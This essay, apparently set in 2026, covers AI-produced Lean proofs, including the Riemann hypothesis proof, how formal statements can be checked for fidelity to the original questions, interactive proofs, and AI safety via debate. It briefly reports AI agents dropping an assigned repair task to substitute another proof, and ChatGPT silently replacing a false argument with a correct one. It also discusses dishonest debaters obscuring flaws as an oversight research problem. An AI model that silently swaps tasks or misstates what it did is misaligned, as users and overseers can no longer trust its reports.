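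The argument in Alpöge's 17 million lines is fairly simple in outline. A zero to the right of the line would make a certain running total over the primes fluctuate too much. The hard part of the proof uses several areas of modern number theory to show that totals of this kind stay below a bound over stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out. So no zero lies to the right, and because the zeros are arranged symmetrically, none lies to the left. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps 14 parts of the argument and links them to the code, but its makers had checked only some of the steps one by one.

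Three days after the release, Alpöge admitted that the 250,000-page figure for the written version was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as about 60,000 pages, which is still far too long for a referee.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had used his blog, Xena, to list four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as the criteria for their certification on 21 November.

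**Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted, so the communities did not have to rely on Alpöge's. In that version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. This statement is much easier to check than the thousands of lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

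One check is whether the code compiles, which means that all of it runs through Lean without errors. For a proof of this size, that takes a powerful computer. Buzzard had found this out earlier in the year, when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. He isolated the code from the rest of his machine, in case it did something harmful, and ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. A failure would have been a surprise, because mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of that theorem in the 1990s, but they had no earlier proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to fall back on.

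Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof without an error on the day of its release. Torres reports that Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University was next. By the following day dozens of people had compiled it.

An author could change the definition of "zeta function" somewhere in 17 million lines of code, then prove something easy under a famous name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that gave the statement without a proof and took its definitions only from Mathlib. Two independent programs compared the challenge with what Alpöge had proved, and both found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib he used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

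*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives Sutherland's results. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean at first accepted all but five of the files, which needed more computing steps than its default limit allowed. It accepted those five after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process one kind of definition in the proof, so they gave no verdict rather than rejecting it. By the next day, current versions of both had accepted the proof, as had Lean's official kernel. Lean4lean worked from the compiled files, while the other programs read an exported copy that contained no code able to interfere with them.

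The communities certified only the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge had also proved a generalised version, which covers a family of related functions. Sutherland and Rubinstein each checked both versions, and Sutherland put the chance of an error at about zero, according to *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (APPSO, 2026).

Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used it to run their checks, so a blind spot in Claude could in principle have affected all three. But Claude didn't write nanoda or the official kernel, and a checker gives the same result whoever runs it. Sutherland published the exported proof (about 62 gigabytes), his logs, and instructions for repeating the main checks. Anyone with a large enough computer can run con-leche on the proof in under four minutes, which makes this check easier to repeat than most psychology experiments.

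On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports that six kernels had accepted it by the next day. At 50 lines to a page it would fill about 1,500 pages, so a team of specialists could conceivably read it. Because it rewrites Alpöge's proof, it adds little independent evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it shows that most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary.

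### A proof on paper

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a second proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared, this one entirely by a human. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, and his draft was 940 pages long. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted it in *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026). He wrote that Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been studying the argument for months and that it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to spend another year polishing the draft and showing it to more experts.

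Masullo starts from a known formula that relates the prime numbers to the zeros of the zeta function. He then measures functions so coarsely that, he argues, only zeros in a narrow band around the critical line can affect the formula. Because he can make the band as narrow as he likes, there should be no zeros off the line.

About eight hours later Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of different AI models. *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026) describes the situation on 25 November. Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve every problem to mathematicians' satisfaction, and that he himself could not vouch for the approach. The mathematical physicist John Baez had pointed out that chapter 13, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Masullo agreed that the draft was far from ready to submit and that its last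 chapters contained quite a few errors. Baez thought the approach worth understanding even if it failed. He also noticed that some AI agents assigned to repair the gaps had stopped halfway and used Alpöge's proof instead.

These reports do not refute Masullo's claim. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage was sceptical of the claim, but gave little weight to the lists of "serious" errors that people had sent him, because ChatGPT often presents easily fixed mistakes as grave. Somebody who understands the subject has to decide which objections matter, and that can take months. A missing chapter is easier to identify. If the argument were written in Lean, a `sorry` would stand in for the chapter, and the list of axioms would show it.

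Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. When a long proof is written on paper, the author's understanding is part of the evidence that it is correct, because someone who doesn't understand an argument is unlikely to get 940 pages of it right. Conrad's standard therefore makes sense for Masullo's draft, but it gives no reason to doubt Alpöge's theorem, since nobody who accepted the proof relied on his understanding of it.

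## What a checked proof leaves to human judgement

In 1979 three American computer scientists argued that a proof like Alpöge's could not win mathematicians' confidence, because nobody would read it. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis were writing about software. Some of their colleagues hoped to prove mathematically that programs work as intended, and to let computers check the proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the three replied that this hope rested on a mistake about why anyone believes a proof:

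1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because many people have read its proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it, taught it and used the theorem in other work.
2. People do this only for proofs they can read and want to talk about.
3. Machine verifications are long, repetitive and dull, so nobody reads them.
4. Machine verifications therefore can't earn belief in the way that theorems do.

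One of their examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that contained a fatal flaw. A reader, Percy Heawood, did find the flaw, as we would expect from the first premise, but only after eleven years.

The conclusion leaves open whether people could have some other reason to believe a machine verification. They believe a pocket calculator's answers, for example, without reading its working.

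The philosopher James Fetzer made a separate objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), which would hold even if people were happy to read machine proofs. A derivation shows that one formal statement follows from others, but not that a formal statement matches anything outside the formal system. For example, a proof may show that a car's braking program always stops the car if the chip adds correctly, but only a test can show that the chip adds correctly. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply Fetzer's argument to pure mathematics, where the gap is between questions people asked in ordinary language, often long before proof assistants existed, and the formal versions of those questions.

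The geometer William Thurston thought that even a correct proof of the right theorem might achieve little. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians aim at human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are a means to it. He wrote that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976 was controversial mostly because people wanted a proof they could understand, rather than because they doubted the theorem. Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published them in a form that few people could follow. Other mathematicians soon left the subject because they thought he was finishing it off, though he believed that much remained to be done.

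In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) writes of machine proofs that theorems are the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding is its product.

### Proving the wrong thing

The match between a formal statement and the question it is meant to express is called fidelity. Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example of a failure on his blog, Xena. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this:

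```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. Fermat was talking about positive numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Lean would reject any proof of this statement, so someone trying to prove the theorem would soon find the mistake. Someone trying to disprove it could more easily be misled, because Lean would accept a one-line disproof that has nothing to do with Fermat. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy can instead mislead someone trying to prove it. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both more than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a proof immediately, because no number meets both conditions.

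Careful people make subtler mistakes, such as one that Kallel and El Louadi describe from the project to formalise Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges. Hales showed that the density inside a sphere of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. In 2017 Scharf pointed out that Hales's argument allowed a different constant *c* for each packing, when the intended statement needed a single constant for all of them. The difference is like that between "everyone in town has a doctor" and "one doctor treats everyone in town". The mistake did little damage, because even the weaker statement implies that no packing of the whole of space is denser than the pyramid.

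Some conjectures are much harder to state in Lean than the Riemann Hypothesis. Buzzard notes that one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. All of those definitions have to be right for a Lean proof to settle the conjecture.

A proof assistant can't directly check whether a formal statement, *S*, is faithful to a question in ordinary language, *Q*, because it handles only formal statements. Somebody must first translate *Q* into a second formal statement, *S′*. Lean may then prove that *S* and *S′* are equivalent, but that doesn't show that *S′* is a faithful translation of *Q*. A third translation would have the same problem. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that the regress can end only when a person judges that some formal statement means what people had been asking.

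Somebody has to judge whether a formal statement matches the original theorem, but a second translation still helps. If its author had not seen the first, and Lean proves the two equivalent, a mistake can survive only if both translators made it. The need for judgement also doesn't show that the judge must be human. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces *LeanTrail*, a tool that searches a Lean project for the statements most likely to match a theorem in a paper, then asks a language model whether any of them means the same thing. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes giving an AI model each paper and its formal statement, with instructions to look for subtle errors. These models can misread a theorem, as people can. The greater risk is that the model checking a translation misreads the theorem in the same way as the model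 that wrote it.

### Two disproofs

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if *n* points lie on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*. Mathematicians came to expect that no arrangement could do much better than a cleverly rescaled grid, and that the maximum would be smaller than *n*^1.01, or *n* to any other fixed power above 1, once *n* was large enough.

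On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that do better by a fixed power of *n*. The same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument, which they had presumably seen in advance. They traced its main ideas to earlier mathematicians, and Sawin later worked out an explicit value for the improvement. Nobody seriously disputed the result, and Gowers said he would recommend it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals.

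In August the company published ten more results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people wrote up the model's arguments with its help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. The machine checking was therefore stronger than for the May result, but one of the ten still led to a long dispute.

In the early 1980s, Alain Connes made a conjecture about von Neumann algebras, which mathematicians can build from any infinite group. Very different groups can produce the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that a group with two properties shares its algebra with no other group. The first property is about conjugacy classes, which are sets of elements that play the same role in the group. Every class except the identity's must be infinite. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity. OpenAI's counterexample starts with two groups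 that have the same algebra. One contains elements that return to the identity after exactly four repetitions and the other contains none, so the groups are different.

Within a day J. L. Nielsen published a paper arguing that one of the groups has neither property. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, reports that Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean but not independently checked whether the other group satisfies the condition on conjugacy classes. In the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Nielsen concludes that the conjecture "remains open" and reports that the paper's own objections compiled in Lean without a `sorry`.

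So Lean had accepted code from both sides. Unless Lean has a bug, it can't have accepted proofs of two contradictory statements, so at least one side's code did not mean what its author said it meant.

Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found the dispute unresolved. A mathematician at OpenAI had publicly rebutted the critique, and others had pointed out an apparent error in its group theory and questioned where it came from. Some people had asked language models which side was right. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell, no specialist had publicly read OpenAI's 223-line formal statement and said what it meant.

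They describe the dispute as whether OpenAI had proved the conjugacy condition for one kind of group and then applied it to another. Lean's kernel catches that sort of mistake. By their account, the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way, so if the kernel accepted the proof correctly, groups that satisfy the condition exist. But the kernel can't check whether the statement's other definitions are the usual ones. The statement's definition of property (T), for example, considers only spaces up to a certain size. That restriction seems harmless, because small spaces are enough to test the property for countable groups, but knowing this takes some expertise.

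The evidence now strongly favours OpenAI's refutation of the conjecture. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) also refutes it, using a different pair of groups. Zhou found them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. A colleague read the paper carefully and three professors commented on it. The two counterexamples are not fully independent, because they rest on the same general principle and OpenAI's models helped to find both. But Zhou's argument is about 20 pages of ordinary mathematics that specialists can check.

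Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten August results. By 10 September they knew of no confirmed error in any main result, though only one assessment covered the Connes chapter. They add that Zhou's pair disproves the conjecture but does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that infinitely many different groups share one algebra.

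### Too few readers

The length of the August proofs was not the main obstacle. Kallel and El Louadi found 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements in the files, so a reader who trusted Lean to check the proofs would have to read just 0.263% of the code.

But that small part is hard to read. The statements contain 218 definitions written for the release, even though every file imports Mathlib. The Connes statement has 22 of them, and another result, about a problem used in cryptography, has 40, including its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP, a standard class of computational problems. Each definition has to match what specialists mean by the same word. OpenAI's records describe the whole development as "agent-reviewed", so they don't show that a human expert compared the definitions with the originals.

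Suppose the specialists in a field can spare *H* hours a month for this work and checking each result takes *a* hours. They can check *H*/*a* results a month, however fast AI produces them. With 200 hours a month and 20 hours per result, they can check ten. If AI produces 50 a month, the backlog grows by 40 every month. Kallel and El Louadi call this "adjudication scarcity", and they think that neither *H* nor *a* will improve much in the next few years.

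They may be too pessimistic. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who welcomes machine formalisation, says that about ten hours of classes taught him enough Lean to check that AI had formalised his papers correctly. Taylor (2026) adds in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he was probably the worst student in the class. He already knew the mathematics in his own papers. But if a specialist in von Neumann algebras can learn to read Lean statements in ten hours, the number of suitable readers could grow quickly once people have a reason to learn. Authors could also reduce *a* by using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, as Kallel and El Louadi recommend.

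Expert readers can also make mistakes. An early audit of another August result found what looked like a serious error in a formula about the probability of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the software used to extract the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, changing its meaning from failure to success. The objection was valid only for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it.

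Many mathematicians will provisionally accept a result without waiting for such an audit. One of the August proofs completed work that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had left unfinished in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly" a Lean version, but that he would need some time to digest it.

### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

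On 8 September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations break down. Whether this can happen was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem, and checking the proof in Lean, a formal verification program, gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI also published a conventional paper.

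Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, but point out that this does not show the paper's proof is correct. In their simple example, the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and produced a valid Lean proof. A careless user might have taken this as confirmation of the false proof.

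In the Navier–Stokes paper, one step controls a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over the points *k* of a two-dimensional grid. The paper's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, while those in the Lean proof shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴. Any power above two makes such a sum finite, so both approaches can work. The final theorem passed Lean's check with the weaker estimate, so it doesn't need the stronger one. But anyone who uses the paper's stronger estimate in other work can't cite the Lean check as support for it. Bastounis and colleagues found another step where the formal proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that either step in the paper is wrong.

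They also prove that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, so it is little evidence of how often a program will misread the papers mathematicians actually write.

Another question was whether OpenAI had solved the problem people cared about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean can't settle this, because the disagreement is about whether the prize problem's official wording captured what mathematicians wanted to know.

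### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of those three had been formalised.

Buzzard examined the 290 theorems that came with code and found about 38, or 13%, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. Some formalisations seem to have been unfinished on the day of the release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but is not the conjecture. He had no reason to think the rest of the code would fail his tests, but many of the papers had not yet been tested.

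Sienicki and Sienicki separate three things that "a result" can mean: the theorem in the Lean file, the theorem in the paper, and the announced achievement. In the Lech case, the Lean theorem falls short of the paper's theorem. The argument over the Navier–Stokes prize is about whether the paper's theorem matches the announced achievement. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, records for many of the formal statements whether they looked faithful to the papers, but warns that a "yes" does not mean anyone had compiled the code.

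Proof checkers also don't test whether a paper gives proper credit. Sienicki and Sienicki report that three assessments of one of the August results, about how hard it is to calculate a quantity called the permanent, found no error in the proofs. The main reservations were about originality and credit, because the general methods were already established and only their application to the permanent seemed new.

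### The 1979 argument today

After the October release, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument they had made with Perlis, who died in 1990. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the release "industrial pollution" and object to machine-checked proofs because the definitions may be wrong, the checking software may be wrong, and a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is right.

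DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the first problem with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians argued for about a century over which solids the formula was meant to cover. DeMillo and Lipton think that definitions written by AI will need the same long scrutiny, and they predict that for "truly interesting theorems" formal provers "will always report *FAILED*".

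The Riemann Hypothesis is an interesting theorem, and Lean accepted a proof of it that November. The objection about definitions is also weak here, because experts had vetted the statement beforehand. It is much stronger against the 218 special definitions in the August release.

DeMillo and Lipton cite the summer's kernel bugs in support of their second objection. The bugs are a reason to doubt a proof that has passed one checker, but less reason to doubt one that several different checkers have accepted. DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to say that a mathematician must trust the language model's reasoning, since the check doesn't depend on where the proof came from.

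DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs earn belief by having readers. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced full confidence in Alpöge's proof a day after its release, when nobody had read it. But mathematicians and programmers had spent years reading, using and criticising Mathlib's definitions and the software that checks proofs. This social process, the kind the three had described, produced trust in the statement and the checkers, which people could then extend to an unread proof. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore right about where much mathematical confidence comes from, but wrong that machine verifications could not share in it.

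DeMillo and Lipton's third objection holds up better. They write that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. That bit is useful when many other theorems depend on the answer, as with the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody learns a new technique from it. Buzzard was similarly unexcited by Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes him as saying it told us nothing about mathematics.

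DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send somebody to explain it and answer questions. Alpöge might have struggled, since he did not fully understand his own proof. But this would test how well people understand a theorem rather than whether it is true, since a speaker can fail to explain a true theorem or convince an audience of a false one.

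Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who supports formalisation, worries that undigested machine solutions will discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that this could happen. But formalisation can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems and asked for help in checking it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof, making only minor corrections, without fully understanding it at the time (Lean, 2026). Scholze said the software had helped people find their way through "the thick jungle that this proof is".

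Taylor uses Lean while he is still working out a proof. A long paper in his field often has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. He and his colleagues have AI formalise each part as they finish it, which he says lets them take bigger risks with the next.

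## Convincing a checker that cannot follow the argument

Lean can check a proof that nobody has read, but only if a person or a machine has first written out every step. In 1985 the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed another way to check a claim, by asking questions about it. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, they described a checker with limited time who questions a far more powerful prover without trusting it, and who may toss coins to decide what to ask. In an interactive proof, as this method is called, an honest prover must almost always be able to convince the checker of a true claim. No prover, however clever or dishonest, may have more than a tiny chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

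### Telling two networks apart

A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. Showing that they differ is harder, because even 30 dots can be relabelled in more than 10³² ways, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every pair of graphs.

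*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives an interactive proof that two graphs differ. Suppose one graph is a chain of four dots and the other is a star, with one dot joined to the other three. The prover says they differ, but the checker can't tell whether they do.

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels and sends the prover the result.
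3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The checker compares the answer with the coin toss.

An honest prover always gets this right, since only the star has a dot with three lines. But if both graphs were chains, a shuffled copy of one would look the same as a shuffled copy of the other. A lying prover could only guess, so it would pass one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds in a row with probability 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

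The checker's coin tosses make its twenty rounds independent, whereas twenty jurors who watch the same misleading film may all make the same mistake. The checker also knows how often a liar would fool it, even though it has no other way to find out whether the graphs differ, while a court doesn't know how often a liar would fool it. As with convictions, though, the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many false claims people bring.

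The checker is convinced, but it has no proof to show anyone else. Its record contains only shuffled graphs and correct answers, which it could have written alone because it knew which graph it had shuffled. SciLogs' *The most unhelpful possible way to prove something* makes the same point with a story about a cave. Peggy shows Victor that she knows a magic word by coming out of whichever passage he calls, twenty times in a row. A hidden camera's recording would convince nobody else, since the two of them could have agreed on the order beforehand. A sceptic would have to call out the passages himself, and Peggy would have to agree to go back in. By contrast, anyone can recheck the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without Alpöge's help.

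### How much a weak checker can verify

Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

A checker with little time can verify answers that it could perhaps never work out itself. For example, a computer might need longer than the age of the universe to find out whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go, played on an enormous board with a limit on the number of turns. A prover that already had the answer could convince the checker fairly quickly.

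The method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*. Two different polynomials of degree 10 are equal at no more than ten values of *x*. If the prover describes the wrong polynomial and the checker picks a value at random from a million, the chance that the wrong polynomial matches the right one there, and the lie goes undetected, is at most one in 100,000. If they don't match, the prover has to defend a new false claim about a smaller problem. After enough rounds, the problem is small enough for the checker to work out the answer itself.

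### Learning only that a claim is true

A zero-knowledge proof is designed to convey only one bit of information, that the claim is true. DeMillo and Lipton complained that unreadable machine-checked proofs also convey only one bit. After the conversation, the checker can work out only what it could have worked out if someone it trusted had told it the claim was true.

Suppose a prover knows a relabelling that turns one large graph into another, and wants to show that the graphs are the same without revealing the relabelling. The prover sends the checker a freshly shuffled copy of one of the graphs. The checker tosses a coin to choose either the first graph or the second, and asks how the copy matches it. An honest prover can answer for either graph, but answers for only one before making a new copy. If the graphs were different, the copy could match at most one of them, so the prover would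 fail at least half the time. The checker sees only random shufflings, which it could have made itself.

Blum (1986) applied the idea to mathematics in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*. A mathematician could use such a method to convince a rival that she has a proof of a theorem without revealing anything about how the proof works.

The game with the chain and the star is not quite a zero-knowledge proof, because a checker could send a third graph of its own and learn which of the two it matches. Goldreich and colleagues also gave a version that prevents this. They showed that every claim with a short, easily checked proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, since it is hard to recover the primes from their product.

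Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Doing so would show that P and NP are different, which was still an open question in early December 2026. benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically no problem has been proved hard in the way cryptography needs.

AI has overturned a related assumption. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. The company then announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption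 Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, adds that weakening an assumption is not the same as breaking a system that relies on it.

One-way functions could still exist, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far too slow to use. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√*n* steps needs more than 10³⁰ steps when *n* is 10,000. IP = PSPACE and the zero-knowledge proofs about graphs don't depend on any of these assumptions.

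### Two advocates and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method for questions that people can't judge unaided. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would use the verdicts to train the systems, hoping that truthful answers would win and that both systems would therefore learn to give them.

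Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Alice's two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. She splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and they continue. After about 20 splits, they are arguing over a single number, such as 91, which Alice says is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and confirm that 91 is 7 × 13.

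Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time decide any question in PSPACE. To catch a lie, the judge relies on an opponent who knows where it is, whereas the checker in an interactive proof relies on random questions.

The proposal resembles an adversarial trial, where each side has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. Developers can use two copies of the same model to avoid giving one side the kind of advantage that a rich defendant has over a poor one. Unlike a defence lawyer, who has to argue for her client, debaters can choose which answer to defend.

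The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This holds in the prime-counting debate as long as Bob can count the primes in any range. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether it holds elsewhere.

### A flaw that neither side can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose a quick test shows that a 600-digit number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none between *X* and its square root. At least one of these two reasons must be false. But an honest opponent who could always tell which, for any *X*, could use that to find a factor.

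In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and others had people debate physics problems and found that the dishonest side could build a long argument in which nearly every step was right. The honest side could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's reasoning is short.

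In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now only estimates the probability of each one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that claim next. Suppose her argument needs all of its 100 steps, and one is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob can give every step a probability of 99%, and Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is then only 37%.

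Bob can also do the same to a sound argument with 100 steps, because Alice would have to show that one of his 99% figures should have been 100%. An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to win only if she can find a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A programmer might do this by running many overlapping tests, so that no single test matters much. Where no stable argument exists, the method rejects true claims along with false ones. It accepts these false negatives to avoid false positives, as a high standard of proof does.

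An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors.

### Debates in practice

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, a program had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. Letting two competing debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later experiments with written arguments had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could see it too, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

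Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. With three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from the critic as well as the model that gave the answer. With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to show which of these mattered more. Letting the two sides reply to each other after the critic's opening statement brought no measurable improvement.

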